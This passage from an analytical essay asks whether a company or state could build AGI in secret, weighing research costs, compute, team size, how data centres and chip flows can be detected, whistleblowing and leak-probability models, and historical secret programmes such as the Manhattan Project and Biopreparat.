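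But an AGI, like a skilled human scientist, wouldn't need to know the results of experiments that nobody has run. It would need to work out which experiment to run and what the result means. A lab can train that ability privately on millions of simulated puzzles, then add the published results of real trials. It is unclear how well this training would carry over to real science. The agent in Liu and colleagues' puzzles receives a complete list of the variables, whereas in the kidney-stone study somebody first had to think of recording the size of the stones.

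## What one closed organisation can gather

Collecting robot data and running medical trials require a great deal of equipment, unlike causal theory, which requires almost none. A lab that wants to build AGI has to work on physical skill, long tasks and causal reasoning at the same time. The argument that AGI could not be developed in secret depends on the assumption that no single organisation has enough specialists, computing power and money to do this.

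### The case for a CERN for AI

Marcus made a well-known version of this claim in a New York Times opinion piece in July 2017. He thought university labs were too small for the hardest problems and company labs, though much bigger, were too short-sighted. He knew both kinds of lab, having worked as an academic and founded a start-up, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber had recently acquired, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). He wanted a centre on the scale of CERN, with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars.

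The state of AI in 2017 made this plausible. The blog post *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) quotes Marcus's complaint that robots fell over while opening doors and that no machine could read as reliably as a sixth-grader. Language models still make things up, but few people would now say they read worse than a sixth-grader. Companies made this progress without an institution like CERN, although they used a lot of published research.

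Marcus restated the case in 2023 with AI safety in mind. He wrote that some problems might be too complex for individual labs and of too little financial interest to companies such as Google and Meta. One of his examples was that AI had no reliable way to anticipate the harm its recommendations might do. Of these two obstacles, only complexity would stop an organisation that is secretly trying to build AGI. Lack of profit only affects what an organisation chooses to work on, and this one has already decided that AGI is worth paying for.

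The range of work inside one company makes the complexity objection hard to defend. In 2025 Google DeepMind worked on the Gemini language models and released Gemini Robotics 1.5 for controlling robots, and its researchers published a theorem on why general agents need world models. These projects cover all three unsolved problems. Google's parent company also owns Waymo, which runs a fleet of robot taxis. The four largest technology companies planned to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, far more than Marcus's "billions" suggests.

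A company with a team in every field may not have the best people in each, and its teams may not work together. Brooks, for instance, thinks university groups have made a better start on touch. But a company can read what those groups publish and try to hire them. A small unknown lab can also read the papers, but it can't employ a specialist in every field.

### Why inventors need colleagues

Work in economics supports Marcus's point about complexity. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing very little and have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need colleagues.

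Jones found both effects in US patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical fields he examined. Inventors' age at their first patent went up by about eight months per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents.

Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

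So hard problems do become too much for one person. But all three men worked at Intel, and a team of two or three people fits into one office. Although AGI would take far more people than a typical patent, the burden of knowledge is a reason to bring different specialists together in one organisation, which large companies do well.

The burden of knowledge is a bigger problem for a small hidden lab. If only a few people know how to take the next step, the lab has to recruit one of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI. A secret project would have to hire from this group or train its own people.

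The organisation would also have to let its people talk to one another, and the compartments Kokotajlo expects would make that harder. A rule that kept Faggin from hearing about Hoff's idea would have protected the secret, but it would also have prevented the invention of the microprocessor.

### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

A small lab might make up for its lack of specialists if small teams are better at having new ideas. Wu, Wang and Evans argued that they are in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). The final version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Nature, 2019), covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products.

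They used a measure called the disruption index. If a paper replaces earlier work, later papers should cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it extends earlier work, they should cite both. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. With 60, 20 and 20 papers of each kind, *D* is 0.4. The highest possible value is 1 and the lowest is −1.

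By this measure, solo authors and small teams were more disruptive than larger teams. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Some of this difference reflects the research that small teams choose. But when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and controlled for topic, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

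In October 2026 the sociologists Huang and Xie challenged the finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026). They point out that larger teams cite more papers, and that a longer reference list automatically lowers the index, because a later paper that cites the team's paper is more likely to cite one of its references too. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of solo authors. When they recalculated the index, disruption increased with team size.

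They also devised a new measure, which calculates the index for each reference separately and averages the results. This average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also identifies recognised breakthroughs much better than the old index. On six lists of prize-winning or otherwise celebrated papers, it ranks a listed paper above an ordinary one 94–98% of the time, while the old index does so 26–79% of the time, depending on the list.

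Supporters of the original finding had already answered a similar criticism. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) agreed that larger teams look more disruptive if one counts only citations from a paper's first five years. But they found that the small-team advantage returns after ten years or more, even after controlling for the number of references, because other researchers take longer to notice small teams' work. This doesn't fully answer Huang and Xie, whose result holds when they count citations over 20 or 30 years.

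However, the new measure is also flawed, because it favours papers with many citations. Suppose one in ten of the papers that cite a study also cites an older paper, and 200 other papers cite only the older one. If the study has 1,000 citations, its score against the older paper is (900 − 100)/1,200, or 0.67. If it has only 10 citations, its score is (9 − 1)/210, or 0.04, even though the same share of its citing papers also cite the older one. Larger teams' papers get more citations on average, so part of their higher score may simply come from having more citations. The test on prize-winning papers doesn't rule this out, because those papers tend to have many citations too.

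The data therefore don't yet show whether small or large teams have better ideas. The answer would matter less to a hidden lab than it may seem, because the studies count a paper's authors, not a laboratory's staff. The Conversation notes that the effect Wu and colleagues found appears even between one and ten people. It also quotes John Walsh, who studies innovation, saying that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers. A company with thousands of researchers can divide them into hundreds of five-person teams and let most of them fail, while an independent team of five can survive far fewer failures.

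### What citations can show about AI

These large studies are a poor guide to AI in particular. In the 2017 study, the only consistent exceptions to the small-team advantage were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, but the data on papers covered only journals. If citations take ten years or more to show who was right, as Lin and colleagues argue, it is too early to judge even the transformer, which dates from 2017.

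*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided the first problem by comparing papers by company and university teams from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers published in 2015, those from companies were 74% more likely to be among the most cited, and company papers scored 42% higher for disruption. In 2022 companies produced 25 of the leading models in language and vision, and universities produced two.

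University papers were more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work. In 2020 the typical university paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the typical company paper. But an unusual combination isn't necessarily an important idea. One of the novel papers that Liang and colleagues mention applied a statistical method to uncertain labels on chest X-rays.

The results fit a possibility that LeCun's argument doesn't rule out, in which open groups supply many of the ideas and a company with more computing power uses them to build the strongest systems. They don't measure companies' unpublished work, because they are based on citations to published papers. As companies publish less, citation data will cover less of their work.

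### What it costs to invent something

Computing power is the resource that most clearly separates a large company from everyone else, but inventing a new method may not take much of it. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned about the dangers of AI, tried to measure how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett looked at Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open-weight models of their time, and their developers had described the training in detail.

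Barnett listed 36 algorithmic innovations (changes in method that give better results from the same computing power) that went into the two models and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the speed of the hardware and compared it with Nvidia's H100 chip.

About half of the innovations needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. About half also needed no more operations in total than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The transformer was one of the innovations that needed little compute. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips of an older type.

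Nine of the 36 used hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a model to check the answer. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, since a team can't test such a method on one machine.

The number of operations per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that used hardly any. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. The table shows roughly what such numbers mean in practice, assuming that each H100 runs at 40% of its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

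| Operations | Example | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | All experiments in the transformer paper | 3.5 hours | under 2 minutes | $56 |
| 10²¹ | The most that about half the innovations needed | 3.6 days | 42 minutes | $1,400 |
| 10²⁴ | A typical innovation in 2028, on Barnett's trend | 10 years | 29 days | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ | One of the largest training runs of 2025 | 990 years | 8 years | $140 million |

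A private person could have paid for the work in the first two rows, and a modest start-up could pay for the work in the third. So a secret lab would not need a large data centre to invent something important, even if costs keep rising as they have.

Barnett warns that his figures leave a lot out. Researchers rarely report failed experiments, and he doesn't count the earlier research behind an innovation or the later tests that confirmed it worked in larger models. He also couldn't include innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept to themselves. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully, so they might have made the same innovations with less computing power.

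### What it costs to show that an idea works

The tests in larger models are the expensive ones. Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. A lab that relied only on small experiments would have many promising ideas and no way of telling which to use.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, show that the reverse can also happen, with an idea that helps a small model a little and a large one enormously. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all the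 improvements together, including the transformer itself, made less than a tenfold difference at this scale.

They then trained models of increasing size, comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the most common design for language models before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 10²² operations, roughly what a typical notable model took to train in 2023, though the strongest models that year took more. They estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cut the computation needed at that scale by a factor of about 350.

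The other large gain came from better dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well for models as small as those OpenAI had tested, which is partly why OpenAI got it wrong. At 10²² operations, the better rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

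Together these two changes saved a factor of about 1,300, out of a total of 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. They compare the savings on a logarithmic scale because such savings multiply, and on that scale the two changes make up 88% of the total (log 1,300 / log 3,360).

The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the result for models hundreds of times larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the savings, but the factor of 350 is much less certain.

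An eightfold saving is still easy to notice, so a small lab would have known that the transformer was good, but not how good. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of a method that makes small models worse and large ones better. A small lab would reject such a method after the first test, and only an organisation willing to spend heavily on an idea with poor early results would discover its value.

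At the prices in the table, testing 1,000 ideas with 10²¹ operations each costs $1.4 million in all. If 100 of them look promising and the lab tests each of those with 10²⁴ operations, it spends another $140 million, as much as one of the largest training runs of 2025. A poorer lab has to guess which few ideas deserve a large test, and it might guess wrong.

Better methods do reduce the computing needed for the final training run. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and did at least as well as a version of Llama 3 that took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Even if it is right, a lab with eight chips would have needed about 40 years for that run. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the American ban on selling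 it advanced chips, and had never been money.

A method can therefore be cheap to invent even though proving that it works at full scale is expensive. A few people with one machine could make a breakthrough in secret, but to turn it into AGI they would probably have to join, sell to or become a much larger organisation. A company that already trains frontier models can both invent a method and prove that it works at full scale in private.

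### Does secrecy make research worse?

LeCun thinks that a closed organisation harms its own research, however rich it is. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview from December, he argued that researchers who don't publish end up fooling themselves about how good their results are, and that a company that wants breakthroughs has to let its people publish. He had an interest in saying this, because he was leaving Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs, and a new company can offer freedom to publish to researchers whom richer rivals also want.

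The mistaken rule about training budgets is a good example of what he means. Two years after OpenAI published the rule, researchers at another company showed that it was wrong by testing it on more models. If OpenAI had kept the rule secret, its own staff might still have found the mistake, since they were training ever larger models, but nobody outside could have helped.

Closed companies have nevertheless made large advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI drew on published research but didn't say exactly how it had trained the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more computation in the main stage of training.

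These companies have other ways to find their mistakes. Computers can check results in programming and mathematics, and customers complain or leave if a product is bad. Rival teams inside a large company can also test each other's claims. LeCun's warning is more convincing for questions that can't be answered quickly, such as whether a new memory system will help a model learn a job over several months. A secretive team could work on that for years, wrongly believing it was succeeding.

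Closed companies also depend on others who publish. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five. The true share developed elsewhere is probably higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. A secret lab can take ideas from the public literature as easily as DeepSeek did, but only while other people keep adding to it. If most of the leading companies stopped publishing, each would have to rediscover what its rivals already knew. The largest would be best able to do this, and a small hidden lab would probably suffer most.

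### Funding without a product

A lab that shows nothing to the public still has to pay for its chips and staff. Until recently it would have needed a government or a profitable parent company to fund it. Now private investors will back research companies for years before those companies have anything to sell.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Three months later, with about ten employees, it raised $1 billion, enough to rent 57,000 H100 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product.

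LeCun's AMI Labs, which has $1 billion, is much less secretive about its direction, because he has explained the basic idea in public many times. According to the biographical note to his conversation with Manyika, he has also kept his professorship at New York University, where researchers normally publish.

Investors in such companies are mostly betting on the founders. They don't need to understand the method, and they can see confidential results. Such a company can therefore develop an idea in secret on a larger budget than most university departments have. But people in the field still know that Safe Superintelligence exists, who runs it and roughly what it wants to build, so its rivals can watch whom it hires and guess at its progress.

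A lab that wanted to hide its existence would have to give up this kind of funding, because news of a billion-dollar investment usually gets out and founders often want the publicity. It could instead rely on a state or one very rich backer. A backer with $1 billion could pay for several training runs the size of the largest in 2025, if prices stayed at $2 an hour and all the money went on training. The backer would still have to find people who knew how to use the chips, and persuade them to leave well-paid jobs without telling their colleagues why.

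## How secret projects come to light

A lab that keeps its work secret still has to buy chips, use electricity and employ people, some of whom will have grievances or better offers. Outsiders may notice the equipment, an insider may talk, or a spy may get in. To learn what the model can do, outsiders need to reach a person or a computer with access to it.

### What a data centre gives away

An Nvidia H100, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws up to 1.3 kilowatts. A hundred thousand of them therefore draw about 130 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Smaller clusters are far less conspicuous:

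| H100 chips | Power (roughly) | Something that uses about as much |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | A home charger for an electric car |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | A small data centre of any kind |
| 5,000 | 6 megawatts | 5,500 American homes |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A small city |

Eight H100s were enough for about half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method for reliably finding all such clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that even 5,000 chips use too little power to reveal a secret site. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them unrelated to AI.

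Large sites are much easier to study. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what an analyst can learn from photographs that anyone can buy. Cooling towers appear as rows of large round fans, and electrical substations as grey lots full of thin steel frames. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site uses, and from that roughly how many chips it could hold.

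The research group Epoch AI applied this method to Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, and estimated its capacity at about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the estimated range corresponds to between 150,000 and 380,000 H100s. A rival could tell from this that xAI had a very large cluster, but not whether the cluster had recently doubled in size.

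Photographs are better for following construction. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from first plan to first use, so competitors can see new capacity coming long before anyone trains a model on it. Photographs can also reveal that a company has exaggerated. The developer of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images from that November showed builders still working on the roof, and by then the company had moved the date for its first phase to December 2026.

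In *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals*, Gardizy describes passengers photographing xAI's Memphis site from a circling propeller plane, on what she calls a secret reconnaissance mission. Photographs from another flight, in 2025, revealed 35 gas turbines at the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the available permits covered 15, and xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

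These successes all involved sites that analysts already knew about. The Federation doubts that satellite images help much in finding an unknown data centre, because many of the buildings look like warehouses. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the work of Epoch AI, which says it can miss sites below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI adds that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it, because AI companies rent computing power from other firms, sometimes under secret contracts.

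A known AI company doesn't need to hide its data centers, because the cooling fans look the same whether the company is training an AGI or its next chatbot.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather have governments track AI chips than search for data centres. Hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to matter, but fewer than 20 factories are essential to making the chips. A government that knew how many chips those factories had made, and where each had gone, would notice any missing chips even if it never found the building that housed them.

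The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement under which the United States and China would jointly control AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips using sales records and inspections. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would still come to 300,000, which is 50% more than the 200,000 chips at Colossus.

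That estimate is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the proposal's team had different intuitions about covert projects and that better analysis is possible. The estimate also assumes that both governments open their records and data centres to each other. Without such a deal, each has to find out what it can on its own. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, which suggests that it doesn't consider the present ones adequate.

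Chip counts also become less informative as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, an achievement that took 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. A hidden lab could then repeat an old achievement on a cluster too small to be noticed. Being first would be harder, because the leading companies would also be using the better methods, on far more chips. A lab with few chips could beat them only with a method they didn't have.

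### Inspectors and informers

Plans for detecting secret AI research rely heavily on people, because chips and data centres are the only parts of the research that take up much physical space. Scher lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to enforce an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, and he puts whistleblowers first.

He suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers or search a lab under a warrant. It is hard to do research without writing down ideas and results, so a search would probably find evidence.

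Scher proposes permanent auditors for companies that everyone knows about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also proposes testing a company's models for improvements that its declared research can't explain. This comes closest to addressing the case Kokotajlo worries about, but it works only if the company hands over the model in question.

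Legal powers also do little if governments don't use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one. A government that makes an accusation risks embarrassment if it is wrong, and may reveal how it knew if it is right.

### Could a rival state tell how far a project had got?

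In 2025, a public dispute arose over whether governments can already see enough of each other's AI projects without inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. The scheme works only if each state can tell how close the others are.

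Hendrycks and his co-authors think secret AI projects are fairly easy to discover. They say one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone's software or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think a government could not realistically hide a project in the desert, because satellites would spot it. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and would not protect the project from hackers or disloyal staff.

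Other researchers agree that AI companies are poorly defended. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which investigated staff, software and the hardware supply chain, found that every AI datacenter is vulnerable to Chinese espionage (reported in Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model without their own government's help.

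The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or network design can matter as much. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to notice in time. At least a dozen American labs were working on frontier models, often at several sites each, which is a lot for any intelligence service to watch. A state that catches a rival spying also can't easily tell whether the rival wants to monitor its work or steal it.

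Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. He also fears that they might miss a new kind of model altogether. His main example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It cost much less than American models of similar ability, and senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

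The example shows less than Arnold suggests, because DeepSeek was not hiding its progress. It had released its previous model, V3, with a detailed report only a few weeks earlier, so American officials could have read about the work that surprised them. A government that overlooks published work may well overlook secret work too, but that would be because it wasn't paying enough attention, and it doesn't prove that progress is impossible to detect.

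Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. This is a fair defence of the scheme, but in making it they concede much of Arnold's case about what states can see. They also expect that AI systems would need months or years to produce superintelligence even after taking over AI research completely, which would give rivals time to react. The delay helps only if spies notice soon after AI systems take over the research.

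Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states can probably see one another's AI projects well as long as frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They also point out that relying on this visibility requires security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but lets in foreign spies.

Hendrycks's argument is stronger for known companies, since an intelligence service that can read a company's internal messages doesn't have to infer what it is doing from the size of its cooling towers. Arnold's is stronger for a project that nobody has thought to spy on. The public learns nothing in either case, because a government that has broken into a company's messages has good reason to keep that secret. Kokotajlo predicts the same outcome for a secret American AGI.

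### How likely is somebody to talk?

The more people know a secret, and the longer they have to keep it, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turns this into a formula to test whether supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret.

Suppose that *N* people know the secret and that each has a small chance *p* of revealing it in any given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a constant rate of failure. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

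*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

"On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs" (Grimes, 2016) uses a chance of about 4 in a million per year that any one person exposes the secret. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people has only about a 2% chance of exposure within five years. With 125,000 people, roughly the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, the chance is about 70% within three years.

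The formula contains a mistake that matters for large groups. The part in the inner brackets is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, and *L* after one year can never exceed 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%. If a million people knew a secret, the chance that at least one would reveal it within a year should be about 98% for this value of *p*, but Grimes's formula still gives about 63%. A simpler formula avoids the problem:

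*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ

This is the chance of at least one leak in *N* × *t* person-years of keeping quiet. It gives the same 2% in the first example and 78% for the Manhattan Project.

The value of *p* is a bigger problem, because Grimes estimated it from scandals that had already come out. His figure of 4 in a million comes from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that by then the chance of exposure had reached one half.

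Using only exposed cases can make people look much more likely to leak secrets than they are. If 100 secret projects each had 1,000 people and lasted 20 years, and each person's yearly chance of exposing the project, *p*, were 4 in a million, about eight projects would leak, on average around their tenth year. A researcher who knew only about those eight and used Grimes's method would calculate a *p* of about 70 in a million, 17 times too high.

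Grimes made another choice that had the opposite effect. He counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 employees as people who could have revealed PRISM, although far fewer probably knew about it. If only 1,000 did, *p* would be 30 times higher. Another of his cases, a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI that involved about 500 people, gives a *p* about 60 times that of PRISM. So *p* varies a great deal between organisations, and a figure from a spy agency is a poor guide to a technology company.

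The model also treats every year and every person alike. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process memoryless, meaning the risk in the next year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. But real leaks tend to come in clusters. A company may have no leaks for years and then several in a month after it fires half a team or starts doing something its staff consider dangerous.

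### Leaks at AI companies

AI companies have had many leaks for such young organisations. In November 2023 Reuters reported on Q*, a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. Readers learned that the project existed, but not how the method worked. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, which grew out of this work.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal message forum in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI's leaders had told the staff in April 2023 but not the public. If about 500 employees heard the news, they kept the secret for about 15 months, or 625 person-years. Grimes's method then gives a *p* of about 1 in 1,000 per year, more than 250 times his own figure.

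Mills's article on unreleased models, which had more than two dozen sources, leads to a similar number. If only 12 of those sources were employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15,000 staff, then about 0.8 per 1,000 staff spoke in a single year, counting only those who spoke for that article.

Both calculations are rough, and both start from secrets that came out, so they probably overestimate *p* for the same reason Grimes does. Telling a reporter about a general worry is also much easier than revealing a specific result that only 20 people know. But *p* would have to be more than 100 times too high for AI companies to be as secretive as Grimes's spy agency. One would also expect *p* to be high. Revealing a company's secrets is rarely as serious a crime as revealing a government's, AI researchers change employers often, and many of them joined because they had strong views about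 the dangers of AI.

The next table applies the simpler formula to both values of *p*:

| People who know | Time | Risk if *p* is 4 in a million | Risk if *p* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 months | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 2% | 99% |
| 125,000 | 3 years | 78% | nearly 100% |

Even with the higher *p*, a few dozen people could probably keep the secret for six months, which is about what Kokotajlo predicts. A secret project that needed 1,000 people for five years would almost certainly leak. LeCun claims that AGI will take at least a decade. If he is right, a company would have to stop its staff from talking for that long, which supports the argument against a secret AGI in a way he doesn't mention.

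A company that has built an AGI also has to decide how many employees may use it. If all its researchers can use the system, the company benefits more, but 1,000 or more people know about it. If only 50 can, the others may notice that a large share of the company's chips is unavailable and that nobody will say why. According to Kokotajlo, 50 people would be enough, because the AGI would do most of the research.

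A leak to competitors can end a lab's lead without making its secret public. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

### Four secret programmes

The history of secret research gives an idea of which channels matter in practice. The four programmes below differ greatly in size:

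| Programme | People | Time kept secret | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | about 125,000 at its peak | 3 years | The US government's announcement after Hiroshima |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ (UK) | a few at first | 27 years | GCHQ's own announcement |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | 30,000 or more | about 15 years | A defector |
| Advanced lithography project (China) | thousands | up to 6 years | People who spoke to Reuters |

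The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of its workers. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about one of its plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing details to the Soviet Union for years.

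In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. A similar gap in publication would be a weaker clue in AI today, because the leading companies already publish so little about their best models that one more missing paper would hardly stand out.

The US Army's official history of the Manhattan Project counts more than 1,500 leaks of secret information. In Grimes's model a single leak exposes the secret, but none of these did. Most of the people who heard something probably couldn't tell what it meant, and American newspapers had agreed to a wartime request not to write about atomic energy. An AI company can't count on either, because many reporters follow the industry full-time and would immediately understand a message saying that a new model could do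 everyone's job.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept a far smaller secret. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, showed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ said nothing until 1997. By then, outsiders had long since found the method themselves and built much of internet security on it. The discovery needed no factory or large staff, so there was nothing to photograph and there were few people who could leak it. A new idea for training AI models would be similarly easy to hide until somebody had to test it at full scale.

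Biopreparat shows that outsiders can have physical evidence and still not know what it means. The Soviet Union set up this network of institutes in the early 1970s to develop biological weapons, soon after signing a treaty that banned them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a related military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated, at first found their explanation plausible.

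Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Thousands of people had worked on it for years. The Soviet state could imprison or shoot them for talking, and it did not let them leave the country. American and European AI companies have no comparable power over their staff.

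The Chinese project is the closest to AI. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export rules keep them out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom used false names at work. The machine could produce the necessary light but had not yet made usable chips. The government's target for usable chips was 2028.

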